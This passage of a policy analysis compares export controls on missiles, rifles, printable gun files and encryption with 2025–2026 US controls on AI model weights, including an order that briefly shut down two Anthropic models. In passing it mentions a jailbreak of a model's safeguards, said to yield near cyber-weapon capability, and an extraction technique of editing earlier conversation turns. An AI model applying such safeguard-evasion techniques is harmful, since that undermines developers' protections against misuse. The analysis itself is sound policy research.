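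There is little public evidence that missiles have leaked from Ukraine. Even Grey Dynamics' *MANPADS Mismanagement in Ukraine*, a private intelligence newsletter that considers the danger high, acknowledges no verified case of weapons being trafficked from Ukraine to Africa. This is weak reassurance, since nobody has a complete list to check against. Ukraine has a strong reason to keep its missiles while Russian aircraft are attacking it. But the Afghan Stingers became a much bigger problem after the Soviet army left, so the risk in Ukraine may be greater after the war.

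### Importers that pass missiles on

The buyers in the Stinger cases apparently wanted to keep their missiles, but many of the Chinese-designed missiles that armed groups now have came through governments that did not want to keep them, such as Iran and, reportedly, Qatar.

Inspections do little to stop a buyer who plans to pass the missiles to another group, because the group will already have them by the time an inspector notices they are gone. The exporter therefore has to judge before the sale what the buyer is likely to do, and refuse to sell if necessary. The guidelines leave the exporter the most freedom in making this judgment. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell whether its officials examined the risk of selling to Iran and accepted it, or never examined it.

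China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it belongs to APEC, which adopted its own version of the guidelines. When Schroeder reviewed the rules in 2007, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, which all produce portable missiles, belonged to none of the bodies that had negotiated them. Missiles that go from China to Iran and then to a militia therefore start with a government that accepted the rules and reach the militia through one that never did.

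Schroeder argues that full use of the known controls would have prevented most of the recent diversions in the region, or at least made the missiles less dangerous. This is probably true, but full use would include China refusing to sell to Iran. The controls are well understood, but China lacks a reason to give up the sale.

Other governments have given little reason to comply with the rules. Schroeder found that UN and government officials mentioned the missiles in Sudan only briefly, usually in a list with other weapons. He asked the US State Department what the outside backers of the warring sides were doing to stop the flow of missiles. The department replied in November 2024 that it knew of no such efforts apart from the renewal of the UN arms embargo.

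### Why some exporters changed

The guidelines changed what some governments do. South Korea set up new controls on missile deals in 2004, shortly before APEC agreed on its guidelines. Russia began including a right of inspection in its Igla contracts, which is weaker than the American duty to inspect but more than the guidelines require. The UK government's *Guidance on MANPADs* treats the Wassenaar text as an existing international commitment under Britain's own licensing criteria, so British officials must consider the guidelines when assessing an export, even though no treaty requires it.

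Non-binding rules seem to work mainly by giving officials who already want to be careful a common standard, which a government can then make part of its own law. The government can also point to the rules when a customer complains about inspections, because other sellers are supposed to require the same.

The guidelines do much less to restrain a government that wants to ignore them. The G8 had no permanent staff, and officials at the small Wassenaar secretariat told GAO's auditors that they could not analyse members' reports. Each member interprets the rules for itself. The groups also decide by consensus, and Schroeder says their collegial atmosphere discourages members from confronting each other. GAO wanted the State Department to press for monitoring within these forums. The department responded with its own plan to track what other governments did, which is useful to Washington but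 gives the forums no power.

Whether a government joined the guidelines poorly predicts how it behaves when it wants to arm an ally. The United States already had strict export controls on Stingers when the CIA shipped them to Afghanistan. Russia tightened its sales contracts, yet its Wagner mercenaries reportedly moved missiles into Sudan. In both countries, export licensing officials were probably doing their job, but covert supply bypassed them.

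### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty gives some idea of what binding rules would add. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 2013, and it came into force at the end of 2014. It covers small arms, portable missiles and most larger conventional weapons. A member must refuse an export that would break a UN arms embargo, or that it knows would be used for genocide or war crimes. For other exports, it must assess the risks, including diversion. It must also report its arms trade every year.

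More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty. China joined in 2020, but the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia, Iran and North Korea have not signed. The treaty has a small secretariat and no inspectors. It has no general ban on supplying non-state groups, so on this point the binding treaty is looser than the voluntary guidelines for portable missiles. States may have accepted the stricter rule for missiles partly because it was voluntary and covered only one type of weapon.

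If reports of a large Chinese missile sale to Iran in 2026 are right, China sold to a customer with a long record of passing missiles on, even after joining the treaty. One sale is not enough to judge the treaty, but it suggests that legally binding rules alone would not have solved the problem.

### A rifle ban ends in Texas but not in California

It is hard to tell from any of these cases what would have happened if a supplier had behaved differently. A change in American gun law provided a much better comparison. Federal law banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles from 1994 to September 2004. When the ban expired, people could buy these rifles again in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, but not in California, which had its own ban. The supply of rifles therefore increased just across the border from some Mexican towns but not from others.

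*Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) used this difference to estimate the effect on violence in Mexico. It compared homicides from 2002 to 2006, before and after the change, in Mexican municipalities at different distances from the border crossings. Homicides rose 60 percent more in municipalities at the crossings into the three states without a ban than in municipalities 100 miles away. The paper estimated roughly 240 additional deaths a year near the border. Gun homicides and gun seizures rose in the same pattern.

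The increase was largest where local elections had recently become competitive, especially in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. The researchers argue that this was because traffickers had long-standing informal arrangements with officials of the dominant party, which broke down once the party could lose. More rifles then made the fighting deadlier. The same supply of guns did much less damage where the old arrangements held.

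The main difficulty is that something else along the Texas border may explain the result. Drug cartels were fighting over Nuevo Laredo, a major crossing into Texas, during these years. The researchers controlled for differences in drug trafficking and economic conditions, which makes the cartel war a less likely explanation, but a study of one border over five years can't rule it out completely. The study is still far better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the missile record, because it has a comparison group and the change in supply had a cause unrelated to Mexico.

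### What one permissive supplier can undo

The rifle study partly supports the idea that one supplier can undo the restraint of others. California's ban did not protect the towns opposite Texas, but the towns opposite California did not see the same increase, even though anyone could have driven rifles there from Arizona. Smuggling takes effort, so permissive sales did most of their damage close by, and California's ban still protected its neighbours.

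The evidence for missiles is weaker because it comes from individual cases. Western restraint has not kept advanced missiles from Iran's allies, which had another source, but it may well have kept them from groups without a patron, such as drug cartels. Nobody knows how many more missiles armed groups would have if every exporter had been as lax as the least careful one. It is therefore safer to say that lax exporters weaken the controls than that they undo them, at least for weapons that have to be shipped.

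Distance gives no such protection against a model file, so the lesson should apply more strongly to open weights than to rifles or missiles. This is an inference from how copying works, and neither the Mexican study nor the missile cases test it directly.

The Stinger audits are more relevant to closed weights that a developer shares with a partner. Even a perfect list of the copies the developer sent would not include copies the partner made later, so the choice of partner matters even more than it did for missiles.

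Some proposals for controlling AI chips use the Wassenaar Arrangement as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an inspiration, but the paper's plan depends on enforcement and independent verification, and the missile guidelines have neither.

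## Court and case records of printable guns and encryption software

The United States has twice tried to apply export law to files, first to encryption software in the 1990s and then, since 2013, to designs for printable guns. Distance does not slow the spread of files as it does the spread of missiles. Copies stayed online and publishers claimed a right to free speech, two problems that missile controls never had.

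### A pistol on the internet

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation run by Cody Wilson, began posting design files for guns for free download in 2012. The best known were for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. After Wilson fired one in 2013 and posted the design, people downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days.

On 8 May 2013 the State Department asked Defense Distributed to take the files down. *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), a Fifth Circuit appeals ruling, sets out the department's reasoning. The department said the files might contain technical data about weapons on the US Munitions List, which describes the kinds of military items under export control. It considered posting the files where foreigners could download them to be an export, so Defense Distributed needed approval first.

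Defense Distributed existed to spread gun designs, but it removed its files when the State Department told it to. It then asked the department to rule on whether the arms export rules covered them. According to Lawfare, the department decided that the rules covered six of the original files. By 2016 Defense Distributed had posted no new files without approval, but all the old ones were available on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

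The State Department did not try to control the equipment used to make guns. Ordinary shops already sold 3D printers. Defense Distributed also sold the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that could finish a metal rifle part, and the department restricted only the files for making gun parts with it.

### Four days of permission

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that a rule requiring approval before publication was censorship, and asked the courts to suspend the rule during the case. The Fifth Circuit refused because the lower court had reasonably put national security first. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the gun files were speech.

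In April 2018 government lawyers were still arguing that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace, but they settled the same month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). The State Department agreed to take the files off the Munitions List temporarily and allow their publication. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the department would also pay about $40,000 in legal fees.

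The U.S. State Department's *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Approval of Certain Files for Public Release* (2018) permitted the release of printable gun files on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge in Seattle suspended the permission on 31 July. *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, extended the suspension in August. The court later set the permission aside as "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

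The government then tried to move control of most gun exports, including printable files, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Twenty-two states sued, and the Seattle judge blocked the move for printable guns in March 2020. A year later an appeals court lifted the block because it found that courts had no power to review the change. Courthouse News reported that the ruling would lift restrictions on exporting the designs, but the Commerce Department had written its own restrictions on them.

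The current rule, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, generally exempts published software and technology from Commerce controls. The exemption doesn't cover gun files that someone posts online ready to load into a machine that can make a complete gun, or its frame or receiver. The department's notice in the Federal Register, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), applies the same limit to files that software can convert to that form with little or no extra work. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), posting such a file counts as releasing it to every country, so the publisher needs a licence first.

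### What the gun rules achieved

The rules delayed Defense Distributed's releases by about five years and changed how it distributes files. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the company took its files offline after New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue in July 2018, and spent the next few months mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence. The company went back online in 2020, but it now screens out visitors from outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence.

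The law deterred an identifiable company and gave New Jersey prosecutors a charge to bring, but it did not remove the files. Even after the 2021 rule, 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security Imposes EAR Restrictions* found gun designs apparently as common as ever on file-sharing sites. In 2019, the printer manufacturer Dagoma had tried spreading decoy gun files that did not work. Decoys waste people's time, but probably only until users learn which copies to trust.

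Local officials have also acted against suppliers of printing materials. *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the county sued a company that makes plastic filament for 3D printers over its marketing ties to printed guns. Filament has so many harmless uses that a general restriction on selling it would be hard to justify.

### Printed guns in Myanmar and in crime

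The Liberator fires one shot, so it was of little use to an armed group. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine, was much more capable. A designer in Germany, using the name JStark1809, released it in 2020 for people who could not buy factory-made gun parts. American export law had held back Defense Distributed for years but had not stopped someone in another country from designing a better weapon.

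Myanmar is the clearest case of insurgents using a gun distributed as a digital file. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups that were severely short of rifles made FGC-9s in small workshops, and pictures of fighters carrying them appeared from late that year. As the groups captured or bought factory-made rifles, they seem to have relied less on printed guns, using them more for training and guard duty. The printed guns were probably most useful in the first year or two. There is no reliable count of how many the groups made.

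A photograph published by First Amendment Watch shows printed handguns that Japanese police had seized by May 2014, a year after the Liberator came out. A court sentenced the guns' maker to two years in prison. In 2019, a far-right attacker in Halle, Germany, killed two people with home-made guns that jammed repeatedly. Some of the guns had printed parts. After a health insurance executive was killed in New York in December 2024, police said the suspect they arrested had a pistol that might have been 3D-printed.

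American seizure figures are much lower for printed guns than for home-made guns in general. Police sent the federal firearms agency, ATF, about 27,500 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. Most of these seem to have been built from kits of unfinished parts, and some of the increase reflects better reporting. The gun-control group Everytown collected figures for printed guns alone from about 20 cities, which recovered about 30 in 2020 and 325 in 2024.

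The Japanese case did not depend on controlling files, because making the guns was already illegal. Laws against making or possessing a weapon still work after its design has spread, which is a large advantage over rules about publication.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States kept strong encryption software on the Munitions List, largely because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

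In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken export law. They dropped the case without charges in 1996, when PGP was already in use around the world.

The State Department allowed the export of an American cryptography textbook with program code printed in it, but refused permission to export a disk containing the same code. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this difference by publishing PGP's code as books. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of code from a later version of PGP and turned them back into a working program.

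The controls had much more effect on large companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days using spare computers. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so the same search on a 128-bit key would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

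For most of the 1990s, export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products sold abroad, even though anyone determined enough could get PGP. This helped intelligence agencies, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. The harm to security long outlasted the controls, because many web servers continued to accept the weak export keys. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using those keys.

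The government moved most encryption to Commerce Department control in 1996 and relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could then export consumer products with strong encryption to most countries after a technical review, and programmers could post source code publicly after notifying the government. The current regulation still exempts published encryption software on certain conditions, but it requires a licence for ready-to-print gun files.

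### Whether code is speech

The courts' role in freeing encryption is less clear than people often assume. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, submitted an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department, along with papers explaining it. The department classified it as a defence article that needed an export licence, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein sued and won in the lower court. But the order against the Commerce Department's rules did not take effect while the government appealed, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*.

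In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint, the kind of censorship that American courts distrust most. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that it was "a huge 'if'" whether the ruling would survive. A few months later the court withdrew the ruling in order to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

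The ruling may still have mattered politically. *First Amendment Freedoms*, a legal case note, says it helped opponents of encryption controls win, and the government announced its new policy only four months later. But American software companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors, which was probably at least as important.

Two later rulings accepted that code can be speech without giving programmers a right to publish any code they like. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules were lawful. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It treated the program as speech between programmers, but allowed the ban because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

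The Third Circuit went further in February 2026, holding in Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law that free-speech law does not cover purely functional code. A publisher has to show that the code expresses something, and judges should look at its technical form, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code and why. The court compared code with navigation charts, which courts have treated as tools even though they convey information.

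Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they expressed, and it declined a chance to add those details. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by the campaign group's lawyers at Everytown Law, treats the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict printable gun files. That overstates the ruling a little, because the court never decided whether these particular files were speech, and a publisher with a more detailed complaint might do better.

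### How far model weights resemble these files

| | Printable guns | Encryption in the 1990s | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | Small | Small enough to print in books | About one terabyte |
| Who can make a new one | A skilled hobbyist | One good programmer | A few companies |
| Equipment needed to use it | A printer or milling machine from a shop | An ordinary computer | Many AI chips, though small models need far less |

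File size is the least important of these differences. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, which would discourage someone who is only curious but not a group that wants the model. The hardware needed to run the largest models is a more serious obstacle.

The most important difference is that leading AI models have few producers. Anyone with enough skill could design a new gun or write a new encryption program, so controlling one publisher did not stop the next. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that about 90 percent of the computing power for training leading models is in the United States and China. A government can send an order to a handful of companies, as the United States did to one developer in June 2026. Even Defense Distributed obeyed a government letter, so a company with billions of dollars at stake very probably would too.

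People can modify a model that is already public, but they cannot easily train its successor, so a government has more control over future models than it ever had over future gun designs. Once a model is released, though, its weights behave much like PGP or the Liberator. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from other people's work. The comparison between open weights and encryption is therefore strong for public models but much weaker for unreleased leading models.

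American controls on encryption became harder to defend as foreign companies sold strong encryption products. An American licensing rule for model weights would face the same difficulty from the start, because Chinese developers already publish capable open-weight models.

A developer could also go to court to challenge a rule that restricts the release of model weights. It could argue that weights are speech, since researchers publish them for other researchers to study. But weights look more like a tool than a text, because nobody reads billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. A rule that requires a licence before publication would be easier to attack than one that punishes harmful distribution afterwards, because a licence requirement is a prior restraint.

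Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the constitution covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expression. The court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its reply on 25 November. The court has not yet said whether it will take the case.

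## Export controls on AI models, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States put AI model weights on its export control list for the first time. It dropped the rule four months later, two days before companies had to start complying. In June 2026 it used a different part of export law against one company, Anthropic, which shut down two of its models worldwide the same evening. Both measures concerned closed models, and neither applied to weights that a developer had already published.

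### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Department's export controls. A week before President Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Most of the rule dealt with AI chips, but it also created a new class of controlled items, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS worried, among other things, that AI would make it easier for non-state actors as well as governments to develop weapons of mass destruction.

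BIS decided which models were advanced enough by how much computation their training took. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A leading AI chip of the time could do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would have needed about three months to reach it. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the best models to do so soon. Computation is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation.

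The rule exempted published weights, however large the model. It also exempted closed models built from published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Finally, it exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published model.

Because of that last exemption, any publisher in the world could raise the threshold by releasing a sufficiently powerful model. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, every American closed model below that figure would have been exempt. BIS thus accepted that there is little point in guarding a model when an equally powerful one is free to download.

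The exemption for published weights also meant that a developer needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. The same regulations require a licence to post printable gun files online. The exemption was therefore a choice, and a later government could change it.

For everything that the rule did control, it sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Closed weights above the threshold | Advanced chips |
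|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | No individual licence for companies based there, if they meet certain conditions | Few limits |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Poland | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse | Limited quantities |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

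A company from an allied country could store controlled weights in the middle group of countries if the facility met security conditions. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad if the developer had used certain chips or servers under American export control.

These are groups of countries, and terrorist groups do not apply for licences, so the rule could have hindered armed groups only indirectly, by keeping closed weights in fewer and better-guarded places. It did not restrict open-weight models, which are much easier for such groups to get.

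On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration told officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule (Kirkland & Ellis, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and promised a replacement. Companies and allied governments had also protested against the rule. It stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it in November 2026 and stated that BIS had never enforced it. Nobody therefore knows how well licensing closed weights would have worked.

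### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers on releasing new models, but ten days later the government used compulsion.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic, an American AI developer, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. They were down by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

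The two sides disagree about why this was necessary, and Rozenshtein (2026) relays both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports named the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

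The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which makes the order harder to explain as a purely technical decision. Anthropic was also already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier dispute. But the evidence needed to judge how serious the jailbreak was has not been made public.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

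The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models, 18 days after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

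### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The company has to stop such transactions until it gets a licence, although the letter does not formally ban them. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

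Chips sold abroad leave the country, but when someone in Canada uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only text is exchanged. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, considers it new both to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that foreigners' use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in 2026.

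The government's best precedent is the rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule clearly covers a foreign engineer who handles the weights. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that a model is released to ordinary users when it answers them, because they never see the weights, design or source code.

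The government could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review answers that the same regulations do not treat ready-to-run software as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also argue that particular answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. But the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer. Rozenshtein also points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

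The order's geographical reach was also unusual. It covered foreigners everywhere, although one of the two provisions it cited concerns military and intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using that provision worldwide, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

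In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer, Loveless, defends the government more broadly, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that advanced AI is exactly what they are for. This argument is persuasive for weights, which someone can carry away, but much less so for ordinary use of a hosted model, which is what the order stopped. The government lifted the order a week after the customer sued, so the courts had little time to decide.

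### What the shutdown shows

The government and Anthropic withdrew two leading models worldwide in less than seven hours. Nothing in the missile record compares with this, including the long effort to buy back the Afghan Stingers. A hosted model stops working when its developer stops running it, and the CIA had no such control over the Stingers.

R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and contrasts software with weapons that inspectors can track by serial number. The argument holds for files that people have already downloaded. But the June order had a chokepoint in the servers that ran the models, and the order worked faster than any missile inspection.

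The order did not remove anything from anyone's computer. Anthropic still had the weights, and users kept every answer they had already received, including any attack code. A copy of the weights stolen before the order would have kept working. The case is therefore good evidence about a government's power to stop a service, but it does not show that a government can recover a model after release.

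The order restricted access by nationality, not by whether a user was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users, an American planning an attack would have kept legal access. It could not, so everyone lost access, including people using the models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign employees could have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

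CEPA, a Washington think tank, dismissed the ban as irrelevant to real cyber risk, which it thinks comes largely from exploitable flaws in commercial software. That dismissal seems too strong if Sacks is right about the jailbreak. But if other public models could do the same things, as Anthropic said, an attacker could just switch to one of them.

Foreign users of a hosted model depend on the United States much as a missile buyer would depend on an exporter that kept the launch codes. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

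### Whether restrictions push people towards open models

A company that has lost access to a hosted model may switch to an open-weight model, which it can run on its own machines and nobody can switch off. If companies do this, the next order to a developer affects fewer people, and the developer sees less of what people do with AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* makes a similar point about broad export controls, warning that they may send business to other jurisdictions and reduce "visibility into where models are actually going".

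*Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open-weight models as one protection against losing access, alongside negotiated guarantees and computing capacity that a country controls itself. It finds these models more capable than people often assume, but also more exposed to politics. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, so a user who adopts them to escape one government's decisions may be affected by another dispute.

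Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send users around the world to Chinese models instead. The problem is again that users can turn to a more permissive supplier, and with AI models, switching takes only a download.

The added danger from customers switching from hosted models to open ones depends on which customers switch. If a bank starts running a model on its own servers, the developer can no longer monitor its use, but the bank was not planning an attack. People who are planning attacks already have a good reason to avoid services that keep logs, regardless of export policy. The larger risk is probably indirect, because more customers for open models mean more money to improve them, and attackers can use the improved versions too. This prediction is plausible, but the June suspension lasted only 18 days, which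 was too short to test it.

A delay can still be worth having even if it ends. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and people can use those months to prepare. The case is strongest in computer security, because once a machine installs the fix for a flaw, later attackers can't use that flaw against it. Anthropic reported that an early version of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If software companies can use such a model before attackers have anything comparable, they can repair many of those flaws first. In July, British and American government testers found that the best open-weight model still lagged well behind closed ones at exploiting software flaws, so there was some time to make repairs.

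Delay helps less where nothing like a software patch exists, because a few extra months do little to protect people from a weapon if developing a vaccine or a new detector takes years. Even in computer security, the restriction has to give defenders access to the model. The June order kept Mythos 5 for two weeks from the operators of critical infrastructure before exempting them, although they could have made the best use of that time.

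So the two arguments are compatible. A short restriction that gives defenders early access can be useful even if some customers leave afterwards, but a sudden, open-ended one gives customers a strong reason to leave and defenders little chance to prepare. A few days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a more orderly system in which the government could block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

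Many critics of restrictions are mainly concerned with competition between countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes policies that impede American open-weight developers as the greatest single threat to that leadership. That may be right, but it does not settle whether restrictions would keep dangerous abilities from a terrorist cell. Restrictions could delay the cell even if they weaken American companies, and a policy that helps those companies could also arm the cell.

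### American and Chinese policy on open weights

By July 2026 some American officials had suggested export controls or other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for what they said was large-scale distillation of American models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". According to Lawfare, he also said sanctions were "on the table". The officials' complaint was more about trade and copying than about armed groups.

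Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. In the copy Microsoft (2026) published, they say American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on any single frontier model. The three named companies have a commercial interest in open models because Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta has published its own. This interest does not make the letter wrong, but it is a reason to check its claims against other sources.

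Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that the companies went too far. It says open models should face the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones. For open models, most of this work would have to happen before release.

The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, it had also not responded to distillation by putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods. The response so far was limits on government purchases, support for American open models and technical defences by the developers whose models were being distilled. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing earlier parts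 of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

Any American licensing system would also raise the unsettled question of whether model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that such a system should include free-speech protections either way.

China's government has encouraged open models. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and Chinese companies now lead in publishing large models. But the government could still restrict their export. In 2020 it added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the list of exports that need its permission, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

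The newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concentrates on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule removed 4E091, the control list's only class for model weights. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country with the computing power of about 760 or more Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a higher risk of diversion.

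The new rule avoids much of the legal difficulty of the June letter. BIS attached the condition to the shipment of the chips, so it did not have to argue that renting a remote computer is an export. This fits the advice in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

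But the rule targets Chinese companies that want to train advanced models. An armed group that rents eight chips to run a model it has already downloaded is far below the threshold. Unless the group is based in an embargoed country or under sanctions, American export law barely restricts it.

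## Experiments on protecting model weights

Export law barely affects an armed group that already has a copy of a model. Before that point, a developer can guard the weights so that nobody copies them, or build the model so that a copy is less useful to an attacker. The evidence about guarding weights is mostly expert judgement and a few leaks. Experiments on models built to resist misuse are better, because researchers can attack a model and measure how long its protection lasts.

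### RAND's five security levels

Developers and their critics usually discuss weight security using a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to staging an armed break-in. It estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, then described five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one below.

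| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
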